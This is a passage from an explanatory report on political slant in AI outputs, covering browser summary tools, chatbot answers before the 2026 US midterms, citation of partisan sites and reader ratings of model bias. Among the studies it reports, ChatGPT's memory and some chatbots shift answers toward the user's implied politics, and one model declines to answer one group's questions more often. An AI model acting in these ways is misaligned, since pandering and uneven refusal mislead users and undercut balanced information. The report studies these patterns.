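| Articles | −0.10 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| Edge summaries | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| Chrome summaries | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Comet summaries | −0.07 | −0.21 | 0.14 |

Every browser's summaries were less hostile to both parties than the original coverage, and the gap in hostility between the parties barely changed. Someone who reads a typical mix of these outlets would not notice much of a shift between the parties, but this does not apply to someone who deliberately reads both sides in equal amounts.

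### A worked example

Suppose a reader opens 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning articles in Edge and reads only the summaries. Edge tones down 34 of the left-leaning articles and 53 of the right-leaning ones, so 66 and 47 keep their full slant. The left-leaning share of what remains is

$$\frac{66}{66 + 47} \approx 58\%$$

In Edge, an even mix of left-leaning and right-leaning articles becomes a split of about 58 to 42 after summarization. In Chrome, 70 left-leaning and 72 right-leaning articles would keep their slant, a split of 49 to 51, and Comet gives the same split. The tilt is therefore specific to Edge as it worked in early 2026, and an update could remove it or create one in another browser.

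The example counts every toned-down summary as neutral, although some only moved from far right to moderately right. It also ignores neutral articles, a few of which gained a slant when summarized. The audit's actual totals include both cases and show the same pattern. Left-leaning texts made up 54% of the slanted articles, 63% of Edge's slanted summaries and 52% of Chrome's.

The Edge reader also sees much less slant overall, with 113 fully slanted summaries instead of 200 slanted articles. The audit did not test readers, so I don't know whether a smaller, unbalanced amount of slant changes opinions more than a larger, balanced amount.

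### The influence of the outlet's name

When the browsers added slant to a neutral article, it usually matched the outlet's leaning. About 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets had a right-leaning summary, and 1% had a left-leaning one. For left-leaning outlets, 6% had a left-leaning summary and almost none had a right-leaning one. The browsers were also more likely to tone down articles that went against their outlet's leaning. They toned down 62% of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those from centrist outlets.

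These patterns may reflect real differences between the articles, but the outlet's name might also influence the model. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same article under different outlet names and asked whether it was left, centre or right. The answers of all six main models, including GPT-4.1, shifted towards the named outlet's known leaning. Invented outlets with political-sounding names had a similar effect.

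Park and Kim also had five open models summarise articles with and without an outlet's name. Adding a name changed the share of people and organisations that a summary described negatively by 12 to 16 percentage points on average. That figure includes both increases and decreases, and some of the change would have appeared anyway because the models' word choice is partly random. The experiment on ratings is therefore much stronger evidence than the one on summaries. The ratings experiment also raises a doubt about the audit's slant scores. GPT-5.2 saw only the text when it scored slant, but news articles often mention their own outlet, which could have affected the scores.

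### When users ask for a side

The browsers' summaries are mild by default, but models can write more partisan ones on request. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for short summaries of 1,000 news articles, divided evenly between left, centre and right according to labels from the media-rating company AllSides. Each model wrote a faithful, a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning summary of every article. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. The table shows how often the label matched the request.

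| Model | Left requested | Right requested | Centrist requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% | 92% |

When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it as centre and rarely as the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse. They suggest that safety training makes models cautious about one-sided language, and that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is less cautious. They did not test this explanation, although they treat it as established in their conclusion. All three models now have successors.

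The gap between left and right is harder to interpret, because one model, Gemini, labelled all the summaries. If Gemini recognises left-leaning framing more readily than right-leaning, every model will look worse at writing for the right. The comparison between models is safer, since Gemini labelled the summaries from all of them. Grok's 83% shows that Gemini can recognise a right-leaning summary when the slant is strong enough, so the right-leaning summaries from GPT-5 and Claude probably were less slanted. Gemini was also one of the nine models, and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

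The faithful summaries are weak evidence of a drift to the centre, although their scores make it look as if the models removed most of the slant. A faithful summary counted as a success if its label matched the AllSides label of the original article, and summaries by GPT-5, Claude and Grok matched only 43% to 44% of the time. A third of the articles carried each label, so labelling every summary "centre" would score 33%.

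But Gemini also labelled full articles from the same collection, and its agreement with AllSides works out at only about 47%. Even a perfect copy of each article would therefore have scored about 47%. The faithful summaries scored only slightly lower, so most of the apparent drift could come from Gemini's tendency to choose the label "centre". The AllSides labels may also contribute. If they rate outlets, as Park and Kim describe, a plain report in a partisan outlet would count as partisan.

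### Summaries that do not drift to the centre

Two other studies seem to contradict the audit. Pastorino and Moosavi found more framing in large models' summaries than in the BBC's own, but they counted frames of any kind, and the BBC aims to be impartial. Xia and colleagues compared summaries with whole articles, many from partisan outlets, so both results can be true.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models groups of articles about the same event, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets in each group, and asked for one combined summary. The models gave too little space to centrist perspectives and too much to partisan ones. This may be because a model that merges several articles keeps what is distinctive in each, and centrist articles have less that is distinctive. The measure may also have affected the result, because Huang and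 colleagues used a small classifier to assign single sentences to a political side, which is hard even for people. The models are from older families than those in current browsers, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a tool for combining sources will behave like one that summarises a single page.

### Neutrality or a lost viewpoint

Whether toning down an article is a fault depends partly on what the summary is for. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P³SUM*, hold that a summary should keep the author's political perspective, and they built a system that penalises any change in it. They argue that existing summarisers often change it by giving only some of the facts or inventing statements. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, similarly think a summary should keep morally charged words that a journalist deliberately chose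 or quoted. By this standard, if a browser softens a third of the slanted articles it summarises, those summaries are less faithful.

Xia and colleagues write that milder summaries might help, because partisan and angry news can deepen hostility between parties and drive people away from politics. But they add that tone helps readers judge how urgent or serious a writer thinks something is, and makes the writer's bias easier to spot.

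A summary can often stay neutral in its own voice and still be faithful to the article by attributing the view to the writer. One article in the audit argued that it was misleading to blame Trump for a particular problem. Comet's summary reported that the article made this argument. Edge's summary said the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. It also reported part of the writer's argument, but a reader could still mistake the article for an open-minded discussion.

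GPT-5.2 had instructions to ignore views that a text merely describes, so a summary like Comet's could score as neutral while keeping all of the writer's opinion. Some of the measured reduction in slant may therefore come from accurate attribution and some from omitting the writer's opinion, but the audit can't show how often each happened.

Condensing can also make a text harsher. The browsers reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, but they reduced fear in only 21% of the articles that expressed fear and added it to 12% of those that didn't. An MSNBC writer spent 20 paragraphs on proposed "DOGE dividend checks", payments to the public from government cost-cutting, quoting both sides and giving detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with short, explicit claims, including that the payments would almost certainly not happen.

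Mild wording also can't restore facts that the article left out. In summarizing the right-leaning report on the homeless shelter, a browser might replace "overrode the objections of 212 residents" with "approved the plan despite a petition from 212 residents", and "will cost taxpayers" with "will cost". The summary would probably score as neutral, but it would still give only the first-year rise in police calls, because the report omitted the second-year figure. Readers would get the same one-sided selection of facts and have a harder time noticing it.

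## Chatbot answers before the 2026 US midterm elections

A chatbot's answer to a political question depends partly on who is asking, how they word the question and which web pages the chatbot finds, whereas a browser's summary button summarizes the same text under the same instructions for everyone who reads an article. Several teams studied these influences on chatbot answers in 2026, some in the last weeks before the US midterm elections of November 3. In surveys, the Pew Research Center found that 8% of American adults had used AI for election information, while the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% had.

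### An audit inside real accounts

ChatGPT keeps a memory of a user's earlier conversations and draws on it in new ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Most audits can't detect how this memory affects answers, because they send their questions through a programming interface, where the model has no earlier conversations to draw on. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied the memory feature with invented personas, which are easy to control but may express their politics much more obviously than real people do in their chats.

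For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, participants installed a browser extension that sent the project's questions through their own accounts and recorded the answers. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. One was "Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?" Participants also told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers never passed on to ChatGPT.

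The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats are essential, because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. One answer with memory and one without would differ even if memory had no effect. The gap between two answers without memory shows how much difference to expect from chance, and the researchers subtracted it:

$$\text{memory effect} = \text{average of } |P - T| \; - \; |T_1 - T_2|$$

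Here *P* is the slant score of an answer with memory on, *T* is the score of an answer with memory off, and the average covers the pairs that contain one of each.

Suppose the two answers without memory score 0 and −1, and the two with memory both score −2. The gaps between answers with and without memory are 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Subtracting the gap of 1 between the two answers without memory gives a memory effect of 0.5 for this question. A single question is weak evidence, but chance differences tend to cancel out over many users and questions.

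Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of every answer on a scale from −3 (most favourable to Democrats) to +3 (most favourable to Republicans). They received the four answers to each question together, shuffled and without labels showing which ones used memory, but an answer that mentioned the user's job or family would have revealed that memory was on. Comparing answers side by side makes small differences easier to detect, though it may also exaggerate them.

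### Small shifts towards the user's own side

Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance would produce a result this large less than one time in a thousand. Turning memory on also moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but the evidence for this is weaker, since chance would produce it up to one time in twenty.

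Both figures are well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. If answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally far in opposite directions, the two sets of answers would be about 0.2 standard deviations apart, or a sixth of a point on a scale from −3 to +3. Experiments on readers can test whether a gap of that size changes anyone's opinion.

The first result measures how far apart the answers are, not how far they are from neutral. It therefore does not show that memory makes answers more slanted, although the Algorithms+Elections Project describes it that way. In one of the project's examples, a Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in Ohio's Senate race. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so memory moved it towards the user's side by removing a slant towards the other side. If ChatGPT leans slightly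 Democratic by default, personalisation could make its answers more balanced for many Republicans and less balanced for many Democrats.

The same calculation would give a positive result if memory only made ChatGPT less consistent, because more scattered answers are further from any answer they are compared with. The second result does not have this problem, since random scatter would not favour the user's own party. This makes it more informative than the first, although its statistical support is weaker.

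An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that nearly every answer moved a little or that a few moved a lot. In the project's other example, a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race. ChatGPT's answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both came with memory on, but if half the answers used memory, this would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

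The researchers found no substantial change in the sources ChatGPT cited or its tone towards the candidates, so they infer that the slant came from what the answers emphasized. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the project as finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Memory changed slant most in answers about news.

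The project calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The true effect of personalisation could be larger than the audit suggests, because ChatGPT can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and usage data when memory is off. The effect could also be smaller for the general public, since people who agree to install a research extension may use ChatGPT more than most and so have longer histories for it to draw on.

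Personalised slant is a form of latent bias, because the user has not asked for it. An auditor with a fresh account would not see it, nor would a user who never compares answers with others. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes similar behaviour within a single conversation. Language models simulated users with different politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating an ideology. Both chatbots adapted their answers to the politics implied in the conversation.

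### Loaded words and built-in premises

Participants in the Princeton audit all sent questions written by political scientists. In ordinary use, people on different sides of an issue tend to use different words for it, and a model can pick up on them. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven were open models, which anyone can download. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were among their companies' smaller models.

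The first test worded each question two ways, once in each side's vocabulary. For example, one version was whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other was whether it should give military assistance to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". The second test built each side's assumptions into the question. One version was how immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and the other was how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers.

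The models either chose one of five options or wrote up to 50 words, which three model judges then placed on a five-point scale. The third test used only multiple choice and kept the question the same, but put a short description of the user before it, such as a man in his 40s who "completed secondary education" and is liberal or conservative. The table shows the gap, in points, between a model's average answers to the two opposing versions.

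| Model | Loaded words, multiple choice | Loaded words, written answers | Premises, written answers | Liberal or conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.79 | too few answers |
| Open models | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.83 to 1.48 |

As expected, all of these gaps leaned towards the side that the wording or the user's description suggested. Across all ten models and both answer formats, the average gap was 0.74 points for loaded words and 1.14 points for premises.

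Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often a change of vocabulary alone made a model switch sides on an issue. The open models switched in 16.9% of pairs and the three commercial models in 4.2%. The commercial figure comes almost entirely from GPT-6 Luna, which switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two switched in less than 1%. In written answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the three commercial models switched in only 1.2% of pairs. For these models, a user's vocabulary usually changes how strongly an answer supports a position but rarely changes which position it supports.

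The large effects of premises are harder to interpret. A question that begins "How does immigration depress wages" calls for an explanation, and a model limited to 50 words has little room to both explain and object. Such a question comes close to requesting one side of the case, so much of the gap resembles prompted bias. The two questions also cover different topics, so a model could truthfully describe the taxes immigrants pay in one answer and competition for some jobs in the other without changing its position on immigration policy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that these answers may reflect engagement with the premise. Still, a reader who asks only one of the questions gets only one side's considerations, as did readers of a single news story about the Klan rally.

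The scores for written answers are also less certain for the commercial models than for the open ones. Any two of the three judges agreed on whether a commercial model's answer was for, against or neutral only 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for the open models. A check against human scorers covered 200 answers, all from open models. The direction of the effects was the same whichever judge did the scoring, but the exact sizes for Claude, GPT and Gemini should be treated with more caution.

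The descriptions of users had a much larger effect than ChatGPT's memory did in the Princeton audit. GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.68 points on a scale four points wide, or 17% of its width, compared with about 3% in the audit. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, but a difference is to be expected. The statement "I am conservative" is a much clearer signal of a user's politics than months of chats about recipes and spreadsheets, and a model forced to choose between five options cannot answer with plain information instead. Race, gender, age and education had little effect on the answers once the description stated an ideology.

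Some models also declined to answer one group more often than the other. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the questions that came with a description of the user, and it failed to do so more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. It gave too few usable answers for Macmillan-Scott and colleagues to include it in their comparison of the two groups.

### What the chatbots look up

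A model's training ends months before an election, so any current information in its answers has to come from the web. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced how five models drew on the web. On each of the 18 days before the election, they asked every model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers.

Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when answering the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and nearly a fifth were to candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news, and it almost never cited a government or campaign site. The most-cited news outlet also differed by model: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

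The chatbots' searches differed in emphasis. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions and hardly ever for polls. A voter could therefore get a report on who is winning from one chatbot and a comparison of policies from another. Neither emphasis obviously favours a party. But a chatbot can also draw on its training data, which may already cover a long-serving senator's positions.

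### Partisan sites that look like local news

The pages that chatbots find include "pink slime", journalists' term for partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. The operators of these sites have spent millions of dollars on social media advertising before key elections, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026).

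NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often chatbots cite pink slime sites. It chose 12 of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and wrote questions based on the candidates and issues they had recently covered. It collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. Two NewsGuard analysts presented the results in *Politico Magazine* on September 25, 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length.

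The chatbots cited pink slime sites in 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%). In 13 answers, such sites were the only sources cited in the text itself, although others appeared in a list at the end. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. Assuming each of the seven chatbots answered 24 questions, which fits NewsGuard's published percentages exactly, ChatGPT cited such a site in 17 answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but with so few questions, the order of the chatbots in between could easily change in another test.

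NewsGuard chose subjects that the pink slime sites had written about, so the "nearly half" figure doesn't apply to election answers in general. For an obscure local story, such a site may be one of the few pages available. Questions about a well-covered Senate race would probably bring up fewer of them. The test is a better measure of whether chatbots recognise and label these sites when they come across them, and almost none did.

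Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells reliability labels for news sources. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it does not make the counts wrong. An exact repeat may be impossible. NewsGuard expects replications weeks or months later to produce different answers, because chatbots and the material they find keep changing (*Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*).

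The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest that this gap reflects how often the sites publish more than any preference in the models, because the left-leaning sites posted far more. If so, a party's supporters could get more citations in chatbot answers just by publishing more pages. The audit counted citations but did not score the slant of the answers, and a chatbot might cite a partisan site only for the date of a debate.

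NPR, the American public radio network, found a case where the influence on the answer is easier to see. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) investigated sites of unknown origin that targeted competitive races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited at least one of them in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so chatbot developers can apparently address the problem.

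In one test, NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories the *Beacon* had published were about McCann. ChatGPT's statement may well have been true of the pages it found, and a fact-checker would have had trouble finding an error in the answer. But the detail it presented as a point in McCann's favour came from a site devoted to describing his plans in the style of a newspaper, and a voter would have had no reason to suspect the source.

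Traditional search engines are not necessarily safer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots and search engines mostly cited or listed state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. False stories are easier to catch than slanted ones, though, because a chatbot can find a published correction of a false story, while nobody publishes a correction of 16 accurate stories about the same candidate.

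Models' preferences among sources may add to the effect of which sources are available. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave language models news articles from 2024 with left-leaning or right-leaning labels and examined which ones they cited. The models cited left-leaning sources more often than conventional search methods did. In controlled experiments, this preference depended on the outlet's name rather than the article's political content. The models recognised an outlet's leaning from its name almost perfectly but struggled to infer it from the text alone.

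That agrees with Park and Kim's finding that an outlet's name shifts a model's rating of an article. It also suggests why so few chatbots warned users about pink slime. A model that rates an outlet's politics mainly by its name has little information about a new site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which sounds like any other local paper.

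## Readers' own judgments of political slant

Most of the audits so far relied on a model judge, or on a few human scorers, to decide whether a text was slanted. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked the public instead. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), 10,007 Americans each made 18 assessments, 180,126 in total, of how 24 models answered questions on 30 political topics. The participants, including many of the Democrats, saw a left lean in nearly all of the models.

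### From paired answers to a score

The questions offered a choice between opposing policies. One question, which Shibu (2025) quotes in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, was whether the federal minimum wage should "be significantly increased or remain at its current level". Others covered tariffs, gun control, school vouchers and birthright citizenship.

Participants saw two models' answers to the same question, without the models' names. As Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

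One question was "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition, writing that it "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers saw it as left-leaning (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* presents two more answers, one from Google's Gemini that readers rated as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova that they rated as fairly right-leaning.

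Responses from Alibaba's model openly took a side as well as emphasising selected points. The ratings reflect both, so they do not measure framing alone.

To score a model, the researchers averaged readers' judgments of its answers. Suppose a judgment of a Democratic lean counts as −1, no lean as 0 and a Republican lean as +1. The average is then

$$\text{slant score} = \frac{\text{Republican-lean judgments} - \text{Democratic-lean judgments}}{\text{all judgments}}$$

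If 45 of 100 readers saw a Democratic lean in an answer, 10 saw a Republican lean and 45 saw none, the answer would score −0.35. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 across all topics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. On this scale, o3's score would mean that judgments of a Democratic lean outnumbered judgments of a Republican one by 17 in every 100. The score would not show how many readers saw any lean, since 17 Democratic and 0 Republican judgments per 100 would give the same score as 55 and 38.

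Nearly all the scores fell to the left of zero, so readers were not judging the answers only against each other. If they had been, the scores would have fallen on both sides of zero, because a moderate answer can look conservative when compared side by side with a left-leaning one.

### Results by party, company and topic

Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought the lean was stronger. The Democrats' ratings are better evidence of a left lean, because the hostile media effect could lead Republicans to see one in a neutral answer but should lead Democrats to see a right lean.

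Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in those from Elon Musk's xAI. Harrison reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This seems inconsistent with the results by party, which imply that both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant in at least one of these two companies' models. Independents may have brought the average closer to zero, or the two analyses may have used different tests.

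Readers saw o3 as leaning left on 27 of 30 topics and as neutral on the other three. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also report that readers saw a widely used model as leaning left on 24 topics. Readers saw Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning left on six topics and right on three, and saw no slant on the other 21.

These counts depend on the number of readers as well as on the slant. If the assessments were spread evenly, each model would have about 250 on each topic. With that many, chance alone could easily produce a score of 0.08 in either direction on the scale above, so a topic with "no slant" may have a small one. Each model's overall score would rest on about 7,500 assessments, enough to detect a much weaker lean, so a model's left lean can be statistically significant even if it is small.

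Hall and his colleagues later repeated the survey with major models released by late summer 2025. Respondents rated all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok was now the furthest left. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models. According to the Hoover Institution, Westwood told a conference in March 2025 that political neutrality is "a moving target" because perceptions of slant vary with the user's ideology and the topic.

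### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance and asked readers to judge the new answers, which contained more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, a Google model's answer gave strong arguments for both positions and included the phrase "no widespread consensus on this issue".

Readers saw less slant in the neutral answers and thought they were better. The drop in perceived left lean was particularly clear among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's announcement of the results, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Republicans also reported modestly more interest in using the models in future. A company, or a news organisation that uses another company's model, can therefore reduce perceived slant by adding a line to the system prompt,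 without retraining the model.

It is less clear whether readers were responding to the arguments from both sides in Google's answer or to its hesitant tone. Only the extra arguments give readers information they might otherwise lack. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to add hesitant words to some answers and opposing arguments to others.

In the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans generally do not want a chatbot that repeats their own politics. But readers may also be less likely to call an answer slanted when they like it, which would produce the same pattern. The results of the neutrality instruction support Hall's conclusion more strongly, because the researchers decided which answers would be neutral before any reader saw them.

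### When an accurate answer looks slanted

The main objection to using readers as judges is that they may call a true statement slanted because it helps one side. Suppose a chatbot's answer about tariffs accurately says that a past tariff raised the price of washing machines. Supporters of tariffs might rate the answer as left-leaning. A company that trained its model to bring such ratings closer to neutral would have a reason to make it omit that fact.

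Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents all see slant on many of them. The first point fits the death penalty well. People can agree on what executions cost and how often courts convict the wrong person and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone, so a model that recommends abolition has gone beyond the facts.

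The reply is weaker for tariffs and the minimum wage, where much of the dispute is about effects on prices and jobs. On those topics, an answer could favour one side simply by reporting the evidence correctly.

The agreement between the parties is good evidence that Republicans are not imagining the lean. But Democrats can recognise that an accurate statement helps their own side, so both parties could see a lean in a text with no errors or unfair omissions. Researchers could test this by having experts check the factual claims in each answer, and then seeing if the perceived lean is just as strong in answers that make no factual claims.

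Hall accepted much of the objection. He told Harrison that an answer that seems neutral may be wrong, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. The three researchers planned further work on questions where the facts are clear.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an example of neutrality taken too far. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that each person had to decide. Google soon fixed the problem.

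Perceived slant matters even when the perception is wrong, because it affects whether people believe correct information. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some also read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation still corrected these participants' misconceptions, but 28% less than in a neutral control group, and they trusted AI less. Both groups talked to the same model, GPT-4.1, so an accusation of bias can weaken a chatbot's corrections even if it is unfair.

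### Where readers and model judges part ways

Hall says surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, so having a language model judge slant is an attractive substitute. But Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could not assess bias the way the respondents did, and Hall reports that models' grades often differ from readers' perceptions. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

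*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares human and model ratings of political lean. Three people and three model judges rated 100 model responses on a seven-point scale. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so each set accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The people and the model judges therefore mostly agreed on the broad pattern but often disagreed about individual responses.

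The researchers deliberately chose the kind of response on which the model judges agreed with each other least, which probably lowered the correlation. But the three people were volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, and they may agree with model judges about slant more than typical voters would.

Model judges can also make errors that favour one side. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An audit that used such a judge would find left slant in neutral texts and miss slant in far-right ones. These errors alone might make models appear left-leaning, which is how Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's readers also judged them.

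Evasive answers are another source of disagreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5's judgments with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judgments differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Readers looking for slant could make the same mistake, since an answer that avoids the subject has little slant to notice.

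Readers also cannot tell what an answer leaves out unless they know the subject or the other answer in the pair mentions it. A model judge with access to the source material could find the omission, but its score would not show whether readers trusted the text. An editor should have a person or a model compare a summary with its source to check that it is complete, but has to ask readers of both parties whether they find it fair.

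Hall suggests that companies combine the methods by regularly surveying small groups of users and training model judges on the answers. This would make the judges better at predicting readers' reactions, but if readers tend to mistake accuracy for slant, the judges would learn to do the same.

### The gap in ratings of 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published comparable reader ratings of models released in 2026. The closest substitute is a *Washington Post* test from June 2026, which Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The newspaper put Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, so the test did not use a panel of readers.

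The table shows the results beside the original reader ratings of each company's older models. The model names and percentages for the results come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Company | Readers' ratings, spring 2025 | Model tested in June 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | furthest left | GPT-5.5 | 80% |
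| DeepSeek | close to neutral | V4 Pro | 70% |
| Anthropic | left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI | second furthest left | Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google | close to neutral | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The sixth model was Arya, from the right-wing social media site Gab, which advertises its "conservative principles". Half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions, so Claude and Grok would differ by one answer.

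OpenAI and Google are at opposite ends in both years, which suggests that readers and the reporter noticed some of the same differences. DeepSeek is the exception, either because its newer model may lean further left or because it may have left out the other side's arguments to stay within 30 words.

The word limit is the test's most obvious weakness. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that almost no real users ask for 30-word answers in ninth-grade language. The 2025 study used the same instructions but allowed longer answers. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said Claude usually has more room for context.

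Yet 93% of Gemini's answers covered both sides in 30 words, so the word limit alone can't explain GPT-5.5's 80%. The *Post* also asked every question five times, and the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

The reporter's categories are also a poor match for the slant readers perceive. An answer with one argument from each side counts as presenting both, even if readers would find one argument much more prominent or convincing. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so presenting both sides is not always an improvement. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and the *Post* counted its answer as giving both sides.

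## Historical summaries by GPT-4o and their effect on readers' opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's default slant changes readers' opinions. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two historical events and then asked for their views on related issues. People who read GPT-4o's default accounts gave slightly more liberal answers than people who read Wikipedia's.

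### Two protests in four versions

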